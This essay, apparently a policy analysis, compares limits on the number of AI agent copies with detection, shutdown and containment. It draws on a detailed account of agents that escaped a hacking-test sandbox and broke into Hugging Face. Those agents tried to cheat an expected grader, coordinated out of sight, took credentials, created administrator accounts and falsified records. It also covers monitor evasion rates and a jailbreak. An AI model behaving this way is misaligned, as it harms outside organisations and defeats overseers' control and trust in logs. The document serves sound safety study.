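Researchers disagree about how close any of this is to working. Aguirre argues that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version, and points out that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives chip-based restrictions its lowest grade for readiness, reserved for measures without a working prototype. The two views are closer than they look, since Aguirre also expects robust versions to need new generations of chips. If the stronger locks arrive only in new chips, the limit will cover existing ones poorly for years.

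### National and international ceilings

Aguirre proposes that governments set two main limits on AI computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. Governments would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce, including the training of the model. They would also prohibit any AI system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Developers would have to report much smaller systems, starting at 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s.

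Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how this could start in the United States and spread:

- The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the ceiling.
- Within about a year, a US agency registers large training runs, and chip makers add controls to their products. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a remote governor.
- The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree on an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
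- Chips report their use directly to the agency, which can propose a lower ceiling as software improves or a higher one if safety research justifies it.

How computation is counted affects whether a ceiling on computing power limits the number of copies. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected an output, including earlier work by other models, back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. Agents that build on each other's work therefore count as one system, while agents that work separately are counted separately. A million unconnected copies could each stay far below the ceiling, however much computing power they used together.

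For connected agents, total computation may matter more than speed. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10 million seconds, or about four months, even without counting its training. Read literally, the proposal would then require the system to stop unless a human had significantly changed its input.

Barnett and colleagues say a government might need the capacity to restrict training, inference, and post-training, which means further changes to an existing model. Once dangerous models exist, they argue, limits on training become less relevant and governments need to focus on inference. A limit on the number of copies is a restriction on inference.

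Their paper also rates how ready the practical measures behind these capacities are. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting computation at the level of a whole data centre rate high. Restrictions on consumer chips rate low, and chips that can run models but not train them efficiently rate medium. Such chips would not limit copies, because they are designed to run them. The paper's proposed moratorium on making AI chips would restrict both training and copies. Rival countries could verify it fairly easily, since chip factories are large, expensive and few.

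Most laws and bills still measure the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but sets no ceiling. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, starting at 10^25 training operations. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026), the pause would stop companies from training or modifying such models, or deploying any that they had not yet released. It doesn't appear to limit how many copies of an already released model they could run. The bill would also let a new federal department contain dangerous systems by ordering them to be disconnected from the internet or disabled, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports.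 The bill remains in committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027.

An international limit would depend on finding the chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that satellites can already identify large data centres and their power supplies, and that inspectors could then recognise the specialised chips inside. It predicts that some states will try to hide future sites, for instance inside mountains.

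Consumer chips are harder to track. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses an international proposal called Plan A. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could issue tradable permits for consumer chips, require designs that cannot train AI, or do both. The redesigned chips might still run copies of existing models.

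Whether a national ceiling is worth having without an international agreement depends partly on how much time a country needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for US legislation to slow development but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. This disagreement is about the pace of developing new models, whereas a company's limit on its own copies can reduce the size of its incidents without an international agreement.

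### Converting computing power into copies

To see how many copies a ceiling allows, we need to know how much computation each copy uses. A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Many models use only some of them, the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 49 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs

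2 × 49 billion × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

At that rate, a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 20 million copies. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, because they often sit idle while data arrives from memory. If the ceiling applies to rated speed and the copies achieve 20% of it, the number falls to about 4 million.

Aguirre estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide about 10^18 FLOP/s, so the ceiling corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips, each running 40 copies. If an auditor overlooked 6% of a company's 100,000 chips, the company could run about 240,000 unrecorded copies on them.

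The conversion from computing power to number of copies is only approximate. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, and agents often read far more than they write. If each copy read nine tokens for every one it wrote, without reusing earlier calculations, it would need ten times as much computing power, and the ceiling would allow 400,000 copies. A larger model would reduce the number further.

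Even so, the ceiling is far too high to have affected the incidents so far. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face evaluation would have used about 0.03% of it if they ran on a model of this size, and about 0.3% if the model were ten times larger. At the smaller size, they would also have used only 3% of the computing power that triggers Aguirre's reporting rules. The ceiling is designed to prevent superintelligence, and an operator who wants to limit incidents needs a much lower one.

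### How a fixed limit loosens

A limit on computing power also allows more copies each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest comes from a post by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the halting paper, listed on LessWrong's *Compute Governance* page, and applies to developers catching up with a level that others have already reached.

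Suppose a fixed limit on computing power allows 1,000 copies today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equally capable copies after one year | After two years | Share of the original limit that would keep the number at 1,000 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 6-fold | 6,000 | 36,000 | 2.8% |
| 60-fold | 60,000 | 3.6 million | 0.03% |

Under Aguirre's ceiling, 4 million copies would become 36 million after two years at the 3-fold rate and 144 million at the 6-fold rate. To keep the number of copies constant, the agency would have to lower the ceiling to the current reporting threshold after about four years at the 3-fold rate and two and a half at the 6-fold rate. The estimates behind these rates mostly concern training, and the computing power needed to run a model may fall more slowly. The two are related, though, since a smaller model that matches last year's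 larger one takes less computing power to train and to run.

Chip prices also affect a limit set in dollars. Aguirre cites an estimate that the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year, which alone would double what a fixed budget buys after two years. With a 3-fold yearly gain in software as well, the budget would buy about 18 times as much work after two years. This assumes that AI companies pass their savings on to customers. Digiday suggests that current prices are unusually low and may rise once those companies need a return on their investments, which would tighten a spending cap.

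A limit set as a share of a company's computing power rises as that computing power grows. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, a 15% share after two years would equal 1.5 times all the computing power the company had at the start.

Operators can also spend the same computing power on fewer copies that think longer. A limit on computing power that allows 4 million copies at ordinary effort also allows 40,000 copies that each use a hundred times as much. As Osogami points out, much of the reasoning ability of modern agents comes from computation they do while running, so the smaller group may solve problems that the larger one could not. Even a strict limit on copies may not help if each copy can keep trying. In the earlier password example, one copy with ten independent attempts has the same chance of success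 as ten copies with one attempt each. To prevent this, the operator would also need to limit how long each copy runs.

Finally, a limit covers only the models that the enforcer controls. Open-weight models have tended to reach the abilities of the best closed models within months, and developers cannot recall them once they are released. A staged release can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability, but the delay may end when an open-weight model catches up, even if the original developer never moves to the next stage.

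### Controls that weaken on their own, and the value of delay

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organisation RAND, explains why a restriction can fail even if governments leave it unchanged. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, software becomes more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more groups find it worth the cost. As the number of groups that want the capability rises further above the number the authorities are willing to allow, enforcement may come to cost more than the authorities can sustain.

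An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reproduce, and five groups would pay that much, fifty would pay $10 million, and 500 would pay $1 million. If the cost falls 3-fold each year, fifty groups will be willing to pay it after about two years, and 500 after about four. Even if the rules stayed the same, an agency with only enough staff to watch fifty groups would be unable to watch them all soon after the second year.

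Export controls and restrictions on cloud computing can raise the cost, but in this example they only delay the process. If they double the cost, the delay lasts until the cost halves again, which takes under eight months if it falls 3-fold a year and under five months if it falls 6-fold. A two-year delay at the slower rate would require raising the cost ninefold.

Delay can still be valuable. Aguirre acknowledges that his ceilings will become harder to maintain, but argues that they would give governments time and more control over what happens next. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to establish a more durable system. Sytsma recommends using the time to put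 safeguards on the later steps between an AI capability and harm. Laboratory materials for a biological weapon, for example, might remain scarce and controllable after the AI model has become widely available.

The value of a delay therefore depends on what people can finish before it ends. Eight months is a long time for a company repairing flaws that Mythos Preview has found in its software, but probably too short to negotiate and build an international inspection system. Staged release seems well suited to problems like software flaws, because the people who get early access are the ones who can make the repairs.

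Sytsma's argument applies less to a company that limits its own copies, because the company doesn't need to stop outsiders from reproducing anything and can lower the limit whenever it adopts a more efficient model. The pressure to raise the limit comes mainly from inside the company, from staff who want more agents and managers who see competitors using them.

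## How a running system is detected, stopped and isolated

A company that runs its own models can in principle stop any copy at any time, because it controls the chips, the passwords and the weights. In practice, stopping takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The fullest public record of these steps is OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill in a closed environment, where a shared server supplied them with software, and they misused the server to get out. The company responded over about a month:

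- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** The server has failed, and a new alert leads responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarts its hacking tests with a rebuilt server.
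- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet by a new route.
- **19–20 July:** After another alert, OpenAI stops the test and finds evidence that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shuts down the whole family of models and locks its weights.

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI had time to prevent it. Detection worked at least in part, but decision-making and clean-up failed.

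### Noticing a problem

Companies increasingly use a second AI model as a monitor to read what agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Sometimes the damage is the first sign of a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the Anthropic document of the same name, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster, apparently while trying to delete only its own. People discovered the mistake because jobs were missing, not because a monitor flagged it.

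If nothing visibly breaks, detection can take months. In April 2026, Anthropic's models gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar points out that this went undetected for roughly three months, until Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. When Anthropic scanned those, it found another incident, which had occurred in January, more than six months earlier.

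A broken monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as having no incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, and this lasted eleven months. Operators can guard against such failures by testing their monitors, and OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

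Even a working monitor misses some incidents. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, its monitor flagged between 91% and 100% of cases in small tests with simulated misbehaviour. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, in ten trials of 40 specially designed attacks, the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time.

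If the monitor caught the other 12 in some trials but not others, it caught 23% to 47% of the 40 in an average trial and missed 53% to 77%. At these miss rates, the 30-minute response in the earlier model would reduce average harm by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.9. Real incidents may be much easier to catch than attacks designed to be difficult. However, the 91% to 100% figures don't account for a second model that filters the main monitor's results, so they may overstate how much reaches a person.

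### Working out what an alert means

Triage is the step where people decide which alerts are serious. They need to know what normal activity looks like, which is difficult when normal activity is itself strange. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes how someone used its stolen credentials for three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of model use. METR's staff often run very large tests that produce odd errors, so they didn't recognise the errors as a sign of theft. A daily spending cap could have reduced the loss even if nobody noticed the theft, but it would have had to be high enough to allow METR's own tests.

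OpenAI's responders faced a similar problem on 27 June. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack, which probably made the alert seem less serious. Around 26 May, another internal team had already noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the communication between agents was. Better monitoring would not have fixed this, because the company already had the information.

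Triage also takes time that people may not have. When Anthropic wrote its report on Opus 4.6, a researcher was reading about 20 transcripts a week, down from about 50 in August. The company is less likely to investigate a rare failure if it sees no clear way for the failure to lead to catastrophe. This is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but a serious incident can first appear as a rare, minor failure. Anthropic has not measured how well its follow-up investigations detect misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones.

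### Deciding to stop

In August 2026 OpenAI published new rules for this decision. Its monitors now read agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. When a monitor flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

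If both steps take the full 30 minutes, agents can keep working for an hour after the monitor flags them. In the earlier example with 10,000 copies, this would double the harm compared with the half-hour response. The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitor flags the activity, so if that takes three months, agents could work for three months and an hour without the response breaking the rule.

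More importantly, a pause is now the default. On 27 June the test could continue because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes $10,000 of work, while failing to stop a real incident costs $1 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real incident is above about 1%. Responders will often be unable to rule out a complicated incident with that much confidence in half an hour, so the rule will probably cause many unnecessary pauses. That may be acceptable, as long as staff don't start dismissing alerts to avoid pausing.

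The rules still depend on someone answering the page. When OpenAI published them, it was still building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had already studied that incident in detail, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

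OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require which response, and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Somani and colleagues also recommend regular exercises. An exercise could reveal, for instance, that the person on call at 3 a.m. doesn't have permission to stop the test.

### Choosing how much to stop

Responders can stop a single run or nearly all agents in the company. Stopping more agents makes responders more likely to catch every misbehaving copy, but it also interrupts more legitimate work.

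| What stops | What may continue | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | Other copies with the same flaw, or agents that the run has started | One task |
| A type of task | The same model misbehaving in other work | All results from that kind of work |
| A model family | Other models with a similar flaw, or versions nobody remembered | All research and products that use those models |
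| All use with tools | Harm through text alone, or programs already left elsewhere | Almost all work by agents |

At the last level, a model can still answer questions but can't run programs, browse the web or send messages. When responders understand little about the incident, the main advantage of this level is that they don't need to know which copies are misbehaving.

Stopping a single run makes sense if the cause is specific to that run, such as a badly written instruction, but if the cause is in the weights, every copy has it. In July, OpenAI first stopped the hacking test, then blocked it from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family. Two days later it also stopped models derived from the main one, and on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used version. OpenAI took nine days to find and stop everything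 it eventually decided to stop.

These delays suggest that an operator needs an up-to-date register of what is running, where, and on which version of which model. Axios points out that powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers. OpenAI is building a tool to find and stop tests by type of work, agent or test. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. MuleSoft claims that the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

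On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, not just those using the models involved. If a pause preserves each copy's memory and the work isn't urgent, it seems better to stop broadly and then let safe work resume than to start with a narrow stop, because the operator loses mostly time. This argument is weaker for a model that customers depend on.

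### Cutting connections and revoking credentials

Responders also cut network connections so that any copy they failed to pause can't reach outside systems. On 20 July OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from the environment where the tests ran. Cutting only the direct connection to the internet is not enough if the agent can still reach another machine that has one. OpenAI had intended the shared server to supply software safely, but it became the way out. The company now bars high-risk work from even indirect internet access, and enforces this with separate controls around each closed environment and around the wider cluster.

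Revoking a credential, such as a password or digital key, stops even undiscovered copies from using it. This can be very quick. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them improper access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Those 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the total time, so revoking the key twice as fast would have barely shortened the period of access.

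Operators can also make credentials expire by default, so that a stolen login is useful only briefly. Anthropic requires people with privileged access to its cloud systems to log in again every hour, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks.

Revocation fails if agents have credentials that the operator doesn't know about or doesn't control. OpenAI's agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face, which only Hugging Face could revoke. They had also created 22 administrator accounts, and replacing the original passwords would not have disabled them. If an agent can issue valid new credentials, the operator must replace the system that checks them, or the agent can issue another.

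### Locking the weights

Locking the weights prevents anyone, including an employee who hasn't heard about the incident, from starting new copies. OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. The lock doesn't stop copies that are already running, because the weights are already loaded on their chips, so responders must also stop those copies.

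Containment also fails if someone has already copied the weights elsewhere. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. The second measure is a limit set in advance that helps containment by giving a monitor more time to notice a transfer. For example, two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, but less than half an hour at a hundred times that speed.

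### Cleaning up and restarting

By this point the incident has stopped growing, and staff have good reason to want to resume their work. In OpenAI's first clean-up, in early July, responders had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

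The agents used a different, previously unknown weakness. OpenAI notes that the model had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board and internet access, so it may have learned to look for such opportunities. If so, repairing the server could not have removed the cause, and the clean-up would also have had to include retraining the model or keeping it out of service.

A pause does not fix the flaw that caused the incident, so an operator who restarts too early faces the same problem again, as Gruetzemacher warns. The operator may be worse off than before, because earlier agents can leave behind material that helps later ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

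OpenAI's second clean-up was much more thorough. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed the 22 administrator accounts. They then began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding from a known clean version takes longer than deleting what responders find, but it also removes what they missed.

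Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and staying in it until the operator has verified that the threat is gone. For an AI system, this could mean running a few closely monitored copies with no internet access. OpenAI took a similar approach after 20 July. It approved each kind of work separately, with restricted network access, and did not automatically restart even lower-risk hacking tests. Limiting the number of copies helps because responders can't be certain they have removed everything, and a mistake is easier to fix with ten copies than with 10,000.

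### Automatic stops and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and deliberate resistance need different kinds of containment. In an accident, systems that aren't trying to escape control might react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. A circuit breaker suits this case because it cuts the connection between the systems before people could, which ends the problem and gives people time to investigate. Stock exchanges already use similar mechanisms to halt trading.

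A system that deliberately resists may adapt to each measure or wait for people to relax it. For such a system, Gruetzemacher proposes escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. They might begin with closer monitoring, then isolate particular systems, and eventually shut down data centres or parts of the network. The most severe steps could themselves cause enormous harm, so he thinks they generally should not be triggered automatically.

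A circuit breaker should also fail safely, so that the system disconnects if the breaker breaks or someone tampers with it. OpenAI's paging system does not yet meet this standard, because a test can continue if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is building automatic termination, which would correct this.

Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they have. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the tests, which sounds like an accident. But after the company closed one route, the agents found another, which is the behaviour that makes resetting a circuit breaker dangerous. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap. When operators are in doubt, it seems sensible to stop the system automatically but restart it only after a deliberate decision. They would lose some working time after a false alarm, but a real incident would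 not resume just because a timer had expired.

### Withdrawing a released model

Stopping a product that customers use is technically similar to stopping an internal model, but far more people lose access. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quick and disruptive this can be. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of these findings, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

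The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Its other models remained available. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), but some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

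Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance, after which they needed usage credits. Customers who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer for Fable 5.

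It is doubtful that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The company argued at the time that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

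If Anthropic had already been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the order without cutting off its American users. An agreed standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks might also have prevented or shortened the suspension. Anthropic is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic plans to start adding protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The proposal doesn't settle when a government should withdraw a model altogether.

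## What the incidents of 2026 show

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested both approaches. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on one set of hacking tests, and the alert of 27 June had given it time to act. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partly independent account alongside OpenAI's own, and draws on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

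### Why the agents attacked

Each test gave an agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to break in using only that flaw. As proof, the agent had to bring back a hidden string of characters. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they improvised. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

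The agents took four hours to work out how to produce the right answer to any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the tests didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the research paper that describes the tests, and they assumed that an automatic grader would make this check. They spent the next few days trying to cheat the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records that would show how the grader worked.

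Hugging Face interpreted the motive differently and inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so both motives were common. About 700 agents took part, but Hugging Face described the attacker as a single agent, so victims may find it hard to tell how many copies they are facing.

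Neither a quantity limit nor containment addresses this cause. Withdrawing the 198 unsolved tasks, less than a quarter of OpenAI's tests, would have removed most of the reason to cheat. However, nobody knew for certain which tasks were impossible, and OpenAI uses hard tasks to find the limit of what a model can do.

### How 700 agents came to take part

OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents shared a server where they could leave notes. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted. Growth was already slowing, but many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

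The attack began with one agent. On 10 July it apparently acted on a request on the board to look for Hugging Face logins, and it found working ones publicly exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board that took part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon another agent ran the first commands on those servers, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

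About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such high participation looks like a shared failure, though it also required an opportunity and a channel. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and at least one refused to join. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. An operator therefore can't count on copies of a model to report each other, however many are running.

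### Whether the group could do more than its members

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is learning about the grader. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a lone agent can't learn from what happens next. On the board, some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success so that the others could learn from the result.

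The rest of the evidence is weaker. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But agents also overwrote each other's files, and one announced a risky plan and allowed only 40 seconds for objections. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to deceive the grader. METR can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. Harm may grow faster than the number of copies when the copies share research like this, but the incident doesn't provide a measurement.

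The shared notes also weakened a limit that OpenAI already had. Every agent had a budget for its run, some much larger than others. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and far more budget left, the founder passed on its research. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for dangerous experiments because they had little left to lose. A cap on how long each copy runs restrains a group much less if other copies can continue the work after that copy stops.

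### Where the response time went

OpenAI records that an agent reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The alert that led to the final shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 the same day. About 281 hours passed between the agent reaching the internet and responders beginning to stop the tests, and 276 of those hours, or 98%, came before the alert.

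Deciding faster would have saved at most 2% of the time, but some of the harm occurred in that 2%. Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own systems. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, responders would probably have paused the tests within an hour of the alert, before either of these happened. The same rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days before the alert. Multiplying copies by time does not capture this difference, because the harm was concentrated in a few short periods.

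Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company shut the agents out on 13 July, a little over two days after they first read data from its servers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords OpenAI's responders had found among the agents' files.

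By the time Hugging Face acted, most of the attackers had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them.

This accident suddenly cut the number of copies, and activity on the board fell sharply, but the theft continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face passwords and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file later on 12 July, then copied source code on 13 July. They already had the access they needed, and using it took far fewer agents than finding it. Reducing the number of copies therefore seems most useful before any of them has gained access.

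### What the investigators could and could not establish

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-ins went, and how well OpenAI responded. Little evidence about containment is therefore available except OpenAI's own account.

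OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the investigators' report. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not repeat the tests with fewer agents or without the message board. Anyone comparing limits with containment therefore has to estimate from the records what would have happened under other conditions.

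There were also far too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and may have made them seem better coordinated than they were. Analyzing about a week of activity used about $400,000 in computing credits. If that cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, an incident with a tenth as many would cost about $40,000 to study. A limit on copies therefore makes it easier to find out what went wrong, which an operator needs to know before restarting the system.

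The records were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contained outputs that agents had falsified, usually in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Still, these agents spent days working to alter their records, and monitoring depends on records that agents can't alter.

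### If OpenAI had run a tenth as many agents

The attack depended on three discoveries: working logins, a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and a way to run commands on them. Suppose 1,200 agents sharing their results would make each discovery a certain number of times on average, and 120 would make it a tenth as often. These averages are invented, but they illustrate how much the chance of a successful attack depends on how often the agents make each discovery.

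| Average number of times 1,200 agents make a discovery | Chance that 1,200 agents make it at least once | Chance that 120 agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 86% |

If the average is five for each of the three discoveries, 1,200 agents have a 98% chance of making all of them, but 120 agents have only a 6% chance. If the average is twenty, the smaller group still has a 65% chance. The agents did sometimes make the same discovery separately. On 9 July, two of them independently gained full control of the machine hosting their closed environment. Averages well above one therefore seem plausible for at least some of the discoveries, and cutting the number of agents tenfold might have prevented the attack or only made it less likely.

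The calculation applies to a limit on total runs. A cap on simultaneous copies would have done less, because the notes stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped. If each of the 1,200 agents had worked for one day, a cap of 100 at a time would have spread the same work over 12 days, about as long as OpenAI took to notice. Later agents did continue the work of earlier ones. After 13 July a new wave found the board and adopted its conventions, and the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July also relied on leftover material.

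Fewer agents might also have been harder to notice. Their heavy traffic caused the server failure that exposed them in early July. With a tenth of that traffic, the server might have kept running, and the agents might have kept the control they had held since 26 June. The incident's size therefore helped reveal it, though server failures are an unreliable way to detect incidents.

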